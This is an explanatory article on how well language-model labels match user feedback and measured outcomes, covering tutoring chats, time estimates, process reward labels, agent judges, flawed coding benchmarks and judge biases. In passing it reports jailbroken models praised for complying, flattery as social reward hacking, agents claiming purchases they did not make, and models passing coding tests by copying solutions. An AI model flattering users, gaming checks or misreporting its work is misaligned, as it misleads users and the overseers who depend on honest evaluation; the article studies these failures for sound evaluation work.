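Even users who keep writing may not say what they thought of an answer. *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) studied students on a university course who got programming help from a chatbot. The researchers used a language model to find 1,912 messages in which a student was still confused about the previous answer, and looked at what the student wrote next.

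| What followed the confused message | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Student was confused again | 443 | 23% |
| Student showed understanding or changed the topic | 201 | 11% |
| Student did neither | 1,074 | 56% |
| No further message | 194 | 10% |

The chatbot cleared up between 11% and 77% of the confusion, depending on whether all the unclear cases are counted as failures or successes. The range is wide mainly because the messages in those cases didn't show whether the confusion was cleared up. The language model contributed less to the uncertainty, since its labels for confusion agreed with those of two human annotators at a kappa above 0.9.

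Even the 11% is a generous estimate, because Sharmin and colleagues counted a change of topic without further signs of confusion as understanding. They did so because people in conversation often move on from a solved problem without saying it is solved. But a student may also move on because an assignment is due soon, and the researchers accept that their measure shows only that the student stopped pursuing the problem.

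A developer checking labels therefore needs a separate category for silence, as with ignored proposals. If the oracle model labels 100 answers as helpful, and users praise 5, criticise 10 and don't comment on the other 85, counting silence as agreement gives 90% agreement, while leaving out the silent users gives 33%. It would be wrong to report either figure.

### Watching the mouse and the eyes

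Behaviour that users don't intend as feedback could fill some of these gaps. Search engines have long learned from clicks, but people seldom click anything in a chatbot's answer. Chang and colleagues therefore recorded mouse movements and used ordinary webcams to track where people were looking. Crowd workers asked questions on unfamiliar topics, read answers from two language models side by side, and said which they preferred.

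Models that read only the text correctly predicted which answer people preferred in about 55% of 695 comparisons, hardly better than guessing. A model that also used the best 50 mouse, gaze and length measurements was right 64% of the time. People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it.

The 64% is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues chose those 50 measurements using all of the data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the model. Measurements that fit the test cases by luck were more likely to be chosen. The same kind of model with all the measurements, which avoids this problem, was right 60.7% of the time. That still suggests a real signal, but the gain over text is closer to 5 points than to 9.

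Mouse movements were more useful than gaze, and a website can record them without a camera. They worked best for long answers, where the reader had to move the pointer into the text box to scroll. For short answers, mouse movements and gaze were only weakly related.

In the shop, a customer who rereads a paragraph about return fees may find it useful or confusing, and the mouse moves in much the same way in either case. The participants in this experiment also had to compare two answers, so they had a reason to read both. They judged answers on topics they didn't know well, so even a perfect prediction of their preferences would not show which answer was correct. Recording people's eye movements also requires their consent, which these participants gave. Chang and colleagues worry that companies might track users without it.

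### Long conversations and survey answers

The length of a conversation is the easiest signal to collect and perhaps the hardest to interpret. A customer who exchanges twenty messages with the shop's chatbot may be enjoying a discussion about hiking boots, or may be asking repeatedly for the return address. Liu and colleagues found that later messages often contained negative feedback and rarely contained praise. A short conversation could mean that the customer solved the problem quickly or gave up. Length is more useful when the developer knows the task, because a return should take a few messages and a language lesson should take many.

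Researchers can use surveys to ask users about things that no log contains, such as whether they feel attached to the chatbot. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used surveys to check model labels. They built 25 automatic classifiers for emotional cues, such as loneliness, dependence or a user's affection for the chatbot, and ran them on more than 3 million conversations. To protect privacy, no human read these conversations, so the researchers couldn't make the usual comparison with human annotators' labels.

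The researchers also received 4,076 responses to a short survey of users. For about 400 heavy users, they could compare the answers with the labels on the same person's conversations. People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had a larger share of conversations with signs of affection, seeking support, and treating the chatbot as human.

The survey answers are useful evidence because they came from the users rather than from another reader of the transcript. But they support the labels only as averages over groups of people. A user who considers ChatGPT a friend may have had fifty conversations, and the survey can't show which of them the classifier labelled correctly. Participation was also voluntary, and people with strong feelings about a chatbot may be more willing to answer questions about it. The classifiers could mark a whole conversation because of a single message,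 so longer conversations had more chances to trigger a false alarm. The researchers ran a separate analysis to adjust for this.

### When approval rewards the wrong thing

Even a clear, honest expression of satisfaction can be misleading, because users judge an answer by what they know at the time. They may approve of a confident mistake, as the misled customers did in Liang and colleagues' experiment.

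Liu and colleagues document a different case in real conversations from LMSYS. Some users tried to "jailbreak" a model, which means getting it to give harmful answers it should refuse to give. When the model complied, they praised it, sometimes to encourage it to continue. The paper includes one such conversation. Liu and colleagues also scored the quality of users' requests on a scale from 0 to 1. In LMSYS, requests whose answers drew praise averaged 0.18, while random requests averaged 0.31. There was no such drop in WildChat, so the problem depends on who uses the system and why.

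If the oracle model correctly labels a jailbroken answer as harmful and the user replies "perfect, go on", a check against user approval would count the label as an error. A developer who trained on the praise would reward the model for complying. *WildFeedback* added a safety instruction when generating improved answers and used a moderation tool to remove some conversations, but it acknowledges that these precautions aren't foolproof.

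Flattery can also earn approval. If a customer asks whether an expensive pair of boots was a good choice, "excellent taste" will probably get a warmer reply than "they aren't waterproof". Phang and colleagues call the general risk social reward hacking, in which a system exploits social cues to get better ratings, for example by flattering or imitating the user. If flattering answers receive more thanks, training on thanks will make them more common, even if the system has no intention of exploiting those cues.

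Time spent with a chatbot can also be a misleading measure of success. Phang and colleagues also report an experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end, but they socialised less with other people. Heavier users were lonelier and socialised less than lighter users, and the heaviest users became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use at random, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more, rather than the reverse. Either way, a developer who treated long use as a sign of success would have given the highest ratings to the conversations of people who were doing worse.

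A later outcome is often a better standard than immediate approval. The shop could check whether the customer kept the boots or had to contact support again about the same return. These outcomes take longer to observe and have other causes, but a chatbot can't improve them just by being agreeable.

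## How well do model labels agree with measured results?

Unlike customers' replies, some outcomes are measured by a clock or a program, such as the hours logged on a task, whether a final answer matches the answer key, or whether an agent changed the right database record. Researchers can calculate exactly how often labels agree with these results, but they still have to check whether the result measures the same thing as the label and whether the clock or program was accurate.

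### Estimated hours and logged hours

In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), the labels are amounts of time. Claude, the company's language model, read 100,000 conversations with users and estimated, for each one, how many hours a competent professional would need to do the work without AI and how many minutes the user had spent with Claude. The estimates of professional time averaged about 1.4 hours, and the two sets of estimates together implied a time saving of about 80%.

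Nobody had timed professionals on those tasks, so Anthropic tested Claude on other tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the titles and descriptions of 1,000 tickets (requests for a fix or a feature) from open-source software projects. Developers had estimated how many hours each ticket would take, then tracked the actual time.

| Source of the estimate | Rank correlation with logged time | Correlation of the logarithms |
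|---|---:|---:|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude, after ten examples with logged times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

On a logarithmic scale, the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from ten to twenty. Squaring those correlations gives the share of the variation that the estimates account for, which is 45% for developers and 21% for Claude. So Claude was almost as good as the developers at putting tickets in order, but much worse at judging how far apart they were. Anthropic calls the estimates only slightly worse than the developers' own, which fits the first column better than the second. (With 1,000 tickets, each figure for Claude has a margin of roughly 0.05 either way, so the effect of the ten examples may be chance.)

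The developers had the advantage of knowing the code and how long similar tickets had taken. If the same person made the estimate and did the work, the estimate may also have influenced the hours they logged.

Claude's estimates were also compressed, meaning that they were too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. An invented case shows why a correlation can miss this:

| Logged hours | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
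|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Estimated hours | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Both correlations are a perfect 1 here, yet the longest task has an estimate a quarter of its real length.

Some compression is reasonable when the forecaster knows little. A ticket that reads "fix login bug" could take twenty minutes or three days, so the best guess is close to the average for such tickets. If the estimates are the best possible given the available information, and their logarithms have a correlation of $r$ with the logarithms of the real times, then plotting the estimates against the real times on log scales gives a slope of $r^2$. Claude's correlation of 0.46 would give a slope of about 0.21, so if one ticket took 16 times as long as another, its estimate would be only about 1.8 times as long, on average. With the developers' correlation of 0.67, it would be about 3.5 times as long. Claude's guesses weren't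 the best possible, since they tended to be too high, but missing information probably explains much of the compression.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) asked models how long they would take to complete a task and then timed them. The small model OLMo3-7B gave estimates that were 1.79 times the real time for easy tasks and 0.39 times the real time for very hard ones. Its estimates had almost no correlation with the real times (−0.06). A program that knew nothing about the tasks and always gave the same number would also have overestimated the easy ones and underestimated the very hard ones. GPT-5 did better, with a correlation of 0.55, but the median estimates of the leading models were still four to six times too high.

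Anthropic also tested slightly different labels from the ones it used. For the tickets, the model received a title and description and gave only a number, whereas for the conversations it received the whole transcript and wrote a few sentences of reasoning first. The extra context may have improved the conversation labels, but the ticket test can't confirm that. Anthropic had no outside check on the other half of the calculation, the minutes users spent with Claude. If the estimates of time without AI were double the true figure, the 80% saving would be 60%. Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks real-world data to validate the estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the tickets than its predecessor, so current models may do better still.

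### Agreement without a clock

Anthropic also reworded the conversation prompt and repeated the labelling on 1,800 conversations. One version asked about an employee "with appropriate skills", and another about a human worker competent in the field. Estimates from the different versions correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on the logarithmic scale.

As with asking the same model twice, this agreement shows that the labels are stable, not that they are accurate. If the model estimates that legal memos take twice as long as they do, it will probably make the same error under either wording. The test is still worth running, because labels that changed a lot with the wording couldn't all be accurate.

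In February 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a note reporting a higher correlation. Seven of its staff supplied 5,305 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent. GPT-4o condensed the transcripts, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with 34 human estimates. Staff made 26 of these for their own sessions, and a colleague who had only the resulting code changes and issues made the other eight. The note compares 0.83 with Anthropic's 0.46 and 0.67, but the three numbers don't measure the same thing. METR had no logged times to compare with GPT-5's estimates, because nobody had done these tasks without AI.

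The correlation of 0.83 between the model's estimates and people's estimates is weak evidence of how well the model's estimates match real times. Suppose people's estimates have a correlation of 0.67 with real times, as in the ticket data. If the model's estimates contain no information about real times beyond what people's estimates contain, their correlation with real times is 0.83 × 0.67, or about 0.56. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.97. The 0.83 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 0.91 for 34 independent estimates.

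People's time estimates can be quite inaccurate. For the financial tasks in *FrontierFinance* (2026), an expert expected 8 to 16 hours, averaging 12.5. The analysts took 6.5 to 35 hours, averaging more than 18. The human estimates therefore also covered a narrower range than the actual times, although some of the extra time was spent following the benchmark's instructions.

METR's labels were typically off by a factor of two or three, usually too high, and METR treats the resulting time savings as a soft upper bound. For one person, the lines of code committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in the estimated minutes. But the transcripts that the model read included the code changes, so this check is partly circular.

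*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates how difficult a task is from which AI models solve it, then converts difficulty into human time using other tasks whose times are known. Difficulty explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of those known times, and the method was more accurate than asking a language model directly for a number of hours. Because the method depends on recorded passes and failures, any errors in the programs that decide them also affect its estimates.

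### Labelling a step by where it leads

In mathematics, a program can compare a final answer with the answer key. Developers often also want a label for every step to train a *process reward model*, which scores the steps of a solution. One way to get these labels is to have a language model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how many attempts reach the correct answer.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team tested this method in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They sampled eight continuations from each step. The *soft label* is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and the *hard label* is "correct" if at least one does.

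Say boots cost $80, with 25% off and a delivery charge of $5 per order. Two pairs cost 2 × 60 + 5 = $125. A model's attempt at this problem might receive these labels (the counts are invented):

| Step | Right endings | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| "Each pair costs $60 in the sale" | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | Correct |
| "Delivery for two pairs is $10" | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | Correct |
| "The total is $130" | 0 of 8 | 0 | Wrong |

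The first step is right, but its soft label is below 1 because one continuation contains a mistake later. The second step is wrong, but it received a hard label of "correct" because in two continuations the model reread the question and corrected the error. The labels therefore place the error one step too late.

If a continuation has a probability $p$ of ending correctly, the chance that a step gets the hard label "correct" is

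$$1 - (1-p)^8.$$

If the model recovers from a wrong step a quarter of the time, the step therefore counts as correct in 90% of cases. On a very hard problem, a correct step might lead to the right answer only a tenth of the time, and it would count as wrong in 43% of cases. Zhang and colleagues explain that the method estimates the chance of future success, while a process reward model should judge whether the current step is right. Using a stronger model for the continuations would only partly help. Fewer correct steps would be labeled wrong, but the stronger model would also recover from more wrong steps, so more of those would be labeled correct.

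The researchers labelled the same 860,000 solutions with an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The two methods agreed on where the error was in only about 40% of the solutions. To find out which labels were better, they trained a reward model on each set and tested both models in two ways. ProcessBench measures how well a reward model identifies the first wrong step in a solution, or the absence of one. In the best-of-eight test, the reward model selects one of eight solutions and is scored only on whether the final answer is correct.

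| Source of training labels | Solutions | ProcessBench score | Best of eight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order reverses between the last two columns. Labels derived from final answers did best on the best-of-eight test, which counts only final answers, but worst when the steps were checked. The best-of-eight differences are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than all three (66.2%). Even so, a developer who had run only the best-of-eight test would have chosen the worst of the three sets of labels for finding errors.

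The human annotators worked on different problems, so the fairest comparison is between the first two rows. Which of those two methods scores higher depends on how hard the problems are. On ProcessBench's GSM8K problems, which are school-level, sampled continuations scored 74.0 and the judge scored 60.9. On the much harder Omni-MATH problems, sampled continuations scored 19.8 and the judge scored 36.1. This fits the arithmetic above, since the model rarely fails from a correct step on an easy problem, so eight failures are strong evidence of an error.

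Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions on which both methods agreed about the error, a procedure they call *consensus filtering*. A model trained on the remaining data, about 40% of the total, did roughly as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Filtering helps because the methods tend to fail for different reasons. Lucky continuations and the judge's misreadings of a step each affect only one method. Filtering can't remove a mistake that both methods accept, and it may discard many correct labels on hard problems, where sampled continuations are least reliable.

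The judge in this comparison is now old. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 as a judge on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and much stronger models have appeared since. Sampled continuations would probably trail a current judge by a wider margin.

### Right answers from wrong steps

A wrong step can lead to a right answer if a later step corrects it, a second error cancels it, or the answer doesn't depend on it. For example, simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes is invalid, but it gives the correct result, 1/4. Eight continuations from that step would probably all end correctly, so the step would get a soft label of 1.

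Zhang and colleagues reviewed solutions with correct answers by hand and found flawed steps in a substantial share, especially on harder problems. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with correct answers but flawed steps. A reward model trained on Math-Shepherd, an earlier public set of labels from sampled continuations, located the error in 3.8% of them on average across four sets of problems. The average was 38.2% for a model trained on human labels and 53.9% for Zhang and colleagues' final 7-billion-parameter model, trained after consensus filtering.

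A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that any one step is correct. If an LLM judge marks the crossed-out sixes as an error and a developer checks that label against the final answer, the developer will count a correct label as a mistake.

### Did the agent finish the task?

For an agent that works in a browser, the label usually records whether the agent did what the user asked. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with experts' judgments. Six experts reviewed 1,302 runs by four models on five benchmarks, with tasks such as shopping, posting in a forum and updating company records. When two experts judged the same run, they agreed 89.3% of the time on whether it had succeeded.

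Twelve LLM judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based checks also assessed the runs. The rule-based checks compare an answer, a web address or a stored record with the expected one. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, so about three in ten of the runs it labelled successful had failed. The rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of 55.9%, so they rejected 44% of the successful runs.

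The judge often accepted the agent's own account. When a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal, the agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. The rules made the opposite error and rejected correct answers. An agent asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park. The check accepted only the name on its own, so it recorded a failure.

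These errors affect comparisons between agents, as the success rates on the benchmark WebArena show:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge and the rules both rank Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead. A developer without experts would have taken the agreement between the judge and the rules as confirmation that Qwen2.5-VL was better.

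The rules' errors would also make good labels look bad. A labeller that matched the experts on every run would have a precision of 55.9% when scored against the rules, because the rules confirm only that share of the real successes. Most of the twelve judges had higher precision than that when the researchers scored them against the experts.

### Better judges, and doubts about the experts

Judges have improved since then, partly through better models and partly through better design. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's Universal Verifier, a judge that writes its criteria before seeing the run so that it can't tailor them to what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives them more weight than the agent's claims. Outside annotators labelled 106 runs to compare it with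 two older designs, WebVoyager and WebJudge.

| Judge and model | Kappa with annotators | Failed runs it accepted | Successful runs it rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, which was at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57. Using a newer model made both older designs stricter, but neither came close to the Universal Verifier.

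Rosset and colleagues describe the rate of wrongly accepted failures as near zero. It was 1% on 140 runs they had used while developing the system, so the 8% on the other 106 runs is a fairer figure. Judging by the published scores, only about 17% of those 106 runs succeeded. With so many failures, wrongly accepting even 8% of them meant that more than a third of the "success" verdicts were wrong, according to the annotators.

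The annotators may be wrong too. After reading the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on success, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed something they had missed, or they may have deferred to the verifier. Rosset and colleagues also re-examined 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench experts had labelled successful, and judged eight to be failures. If those experts were too generous, some of the "successful" runs that the rules rejected had really failed, and the rules were more accurate than they appeared.

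A judge can also be too harsh. *PROBE* (2026) used one to find agents' violations of company policy. The judge flagged 77% of 207 cases, while human reviewers flagged 20%. It missed only four violations but raised 121 false alarms, so about a quarter of its flags were right. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a judge that decided whether the final screen satisfied the task agreed with people on 87 of 100 runs. Checking whether a screen shows what the user asked for is probably easier than checking whether an agent broke a policy, so a developer can't assume that a judge will do well on one task because it does well on the other.

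### When the programmatic check is wrong

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines how often programmatic checks reject good work. The researchers audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed the 74 on which the models disagreed, plus a sample of 30 others. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the check had scored it as a failure. In another 4.7%, the task was impossible, such as one that required a battery percentage on a virtual machine without a battery reading.

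The 10.7% is a share of recorded failures, while the 44% in AgentRewardBench is a share of real successes, so the two can't be compared directly. If 300 of 1,000 runs succeeded, the rules' recall and precision imply that they would accept 168 of the successes and 32 failures. Of the 800 runs recorded as failures, 132, or about 17%, would be successes. Most of Dong and colleagues' runs came from AgentRewardBench, and 8 of the 93 recorded failures among those, or about 9%, were successes. The gap between 17% and 9% may come from chance, a different mix of tasks or stricter reviewers.

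How reliable a check is depends largely on what it reads. WebArena, which often compares text, wrongly rejected 5 of the 23 runs in the audit. WorkArena inspects records in a company database, and the audit found no wrong verdicts among its 24 runs. In *OpenComputer* (2026), checks that read the exact state of the application matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while an LLM judge with the same checklist matched them on 95. Some runs looked right on the screen but had left the wrong data behind. Checks with direct access can still be wrong. *SCALECUA* (2026) generated tasks together with executable checks, which matched expert verdicts on 82.5% of 160 runs.

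Dong and colleagues examined only recorded failures, so their audit can't show how often a check accepts bad work. Software tests provide evidence of both kinds of error, accepting bad work and rejecting good work.

### Tests that reject good code and accept bad code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of each problem and writes a patch (a change to the code), which counts as correct if it passes tests the model hasn't seen. Epoch AI, a research institute, once estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems were flawed.

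OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a higher figure. Engineers found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 problems they reviewed, which the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description does not give that name, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name fails.

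OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space while the hidden test required two. Engineers judged the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks to be weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The Decoder also reports that some models passed by copying the solution from a project's history.

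METR (2026) separately tested whether project maintainers would merge AI-written patches that had passed the tests. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. About half of the patches that passed were not good enough to merge. This estimate allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had already merged. They rejected some AI-written patches for style, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt, so newer models given feedback might do better.

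METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 59.4%, though the two audits measured different things. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are most likely. Its engineers also judged the tests, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches, which may have faults of their own even if the test they failed was unfair.

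## Which systematic errors do model-made labels carry?

A model can make the same labeling mistake every time it runs, as a faulty software test does, and running it again then doesn't help. This kind of *systematic error* pushes many labels in the same direction, whereas *random error* varies from label to label without a pattern.

Suppose refunds become possible at turn 9 on average, and a developer wants to estimate this from model labels. One labeller is right on average, and another is a turn too early on average. The individual labels of both scatter by about 3 turns. If $b$ is the average error, $\sigma$ the scatter and $n$ the number of labels, the typical error of the estimate is

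$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}.$$

With 25 labels, the scatter gives a 95% margin of about 1.2 turns, so an estimate of turn 8 doesn't rule out turn 9. With 10,000 labels, the margin falls to 0.06 turns and the unbiased labeller's estimate is almost exact. The early labeller's estimate is still turn 8, but the narrow margin makes it look certain.

Random errors in yes-or-no labels don't fully cancel out when one answer is much more common than the other. If a refund is possible on 5% of turns and the labeller gets a random 10% of turns wrong, it will label a refund as possible on 14% of turns, because there are far more turns where it can wrongly label a refund as possible than turns where it can miss one. Labelling every turn five times and taking the majority would cut this to about 6% if the mistakes were independent, but it would stay at 14% if the model made the same mistakes every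 time.

Models often repeat their mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Kaihua Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate computer science course asked OpenAI models difficult science questions 50 times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Newer models answer far more of these questions correctly, but asking a model again can't correct a mistake it makes every time.

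(The terms vary between papers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, call errors "systematic" when they come from ambiguity in the task, and "random" when they are specific to the annotator. A model's stable bias would count as random there.)

### Favouring its own answers

Several experiments have found that LLM judges favour answers they wrote themselves, perhaps because they recognise the style. But a judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four earlier experiments with a control to separate these explanations. It compared how often a judge chose its own inferior answer with how often it chose an equally inferior answer from another model.

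On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 33.5% of its votes, which looks like self-preference until one learns that it gave other models' wrong answers about 8 points more. Gemma 2 9B really did favour itself on general requests. It gave its own inferior answers 43.5%, about 23 points more than it gave to others'. Across all the experiments, about half of the results remained statistically significant. (The paper's introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, while its abstract seems to attach the same number to the results that survived, so the individual results are a safer guide.)

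Using a different model as the judge helps only partly, because judges also favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges marked free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% correct against 41%. For every judge, similarity still predicted the score after adjusting for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. This can happen even if style plays no part, because a judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake.

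The shop could use a later outcome to detect this bias if it assigned customers to two chatbots at random. Suppose the oracle model labels 80% of each chatbot's answers as helpful, but customers contact support again twice as often after "helpful" answers from the chatbot in the oracle's own model family. The labels then overrate answers from that family. Immediate thanks from customers would be a weaker test, because the style that gets an answer labeled helpful may also please customers.

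### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 requests. They trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other.

The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in only 40%. The average is 50%, and each judge gives its own student 10 points more than that, so the score is 10/50, or 20%. If one student were better, both judges would pick it more often, so differences in quality largely cancel out.

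| How the judge relates to the model that supplied the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---:|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The supplier had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |
| Same model, but it only chose between pairs of answers | 5.2% |

These scores are for students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero, so the effect doesn't occur with every pair of models. The last row is the closest to ordinary labelling because the large model supplied verdicts instead of text. Verdicts seem to pass on much less of a teacher's preferences than whole answers do, although the students trained on verdicts had first trained on human-written examples.

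The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier picked the right student out of three 82.4% of the time. The answers therefore carried recognisable traces of the teachers. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

The shop chats in ABCD+ carry a related risk because GPT-4.1-mini labelled both the training set and the test set. An agent that learns the labeller's mistakes will score higher on that test than one that avoids them. Scoring the agent against the log of clicks could reveal this, because copying the labeller's habits would not raise its score there unless the human agents had the same habits.

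### Order and length

When a language model judges two answers, its verdict can depend on their order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles and four judges compare the summaries in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order changed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. Most judges favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. The researchers suggest that judges rely on position when they detect little difference in quality. Allowing ties and having judges assess each criterion before giving a verdict reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

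Position bias varied widely among the 21 judges tested in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 chose each position almost equally often, while Qwen 3 8B chose one of them about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a clear position bias even though it gave nearly the same verdicts when the test was repeated. A judge can also average near 50% and still be unstable. If it always picked whichever answer came first in one fifth of pairs and whichever came second in another fifth, it would show no bias on average, but 40% of its verdicts would change with the order.

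Swapping the order of the answers is enough to detect this error, even without a known outcome. Verdicts that change after the swap are also less reliable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that these verdicts matched the reference answer in 47–51% of cases, about as often as a coin toss, while verdicts that stayed the same matched it in 60–69%. The stable verdicts were still wrong about a third of the time, so they can need checking too.

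The evidence on length is more divided. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons. Some of those summaries may have won because they contained more. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won only 57%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the direction of the bias depends on the judge. Three judges chose padded answers more often, Claude chose shorter ones more often, and GPT-4o was almost neutral.

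Norman and colleagues found hardly any length bias, with correlations between length and verdict below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Those values look too small, because over 2,391 pairs even a judge whose verdicts were unrelated to length would typically show a correlation of about 0.016 by chance. Their calculation may therefore hide part of the effect.

In the shop, comparing the labels with whether the customer's return went through would help expose a preference for length. If longer answers to similar requests get better labels but don't lead to more successful returns, the labeller is rewarding length itself. Reading time would be a misleading check, since longer answers take longer to read whether or not they help.

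### The wording of the prompt

A developer usually labels a whole dataset with one prompt, so any quirk in the prompt's wording affects every label. Camuffo and colleagues rewrote a prompt in several ways without changing its meaning. Restructuring its clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other versions, while replacing words with synonyms made little difference. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) therefore recommends treating a prompt as a measuring instrument that needs calibration and testing a range of wordings.

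A model's labels can even depend on which letter stands for which answer. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tests models that decide whether to flag content. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the acceptable items, but only 33% after the researchers swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On another benchmark, Gemma 2 9B went from flagging too much to missing 46% of what it should have flagged after the same swap. These are small models from 2024, and larger ones are probably steadier, as Claude was when Anthropic reworded its prompt for time estimates.

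A developer can use outcomes to tell which of two prompt wordings is better. The developer runs both on the same chats and counts how many clicks each one labels in time and how many of its labels have no matching click. If the developer tries twenty wordings, one will probably match the log well by luck, so it's important to choose the wording on some chats and report its score on others.

### Overused categories and missing opinions

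Models also tend to use some categories too often. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and the majority label counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs. About half of their wrong labels on those pairs were "contradiction", although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of the whole set.

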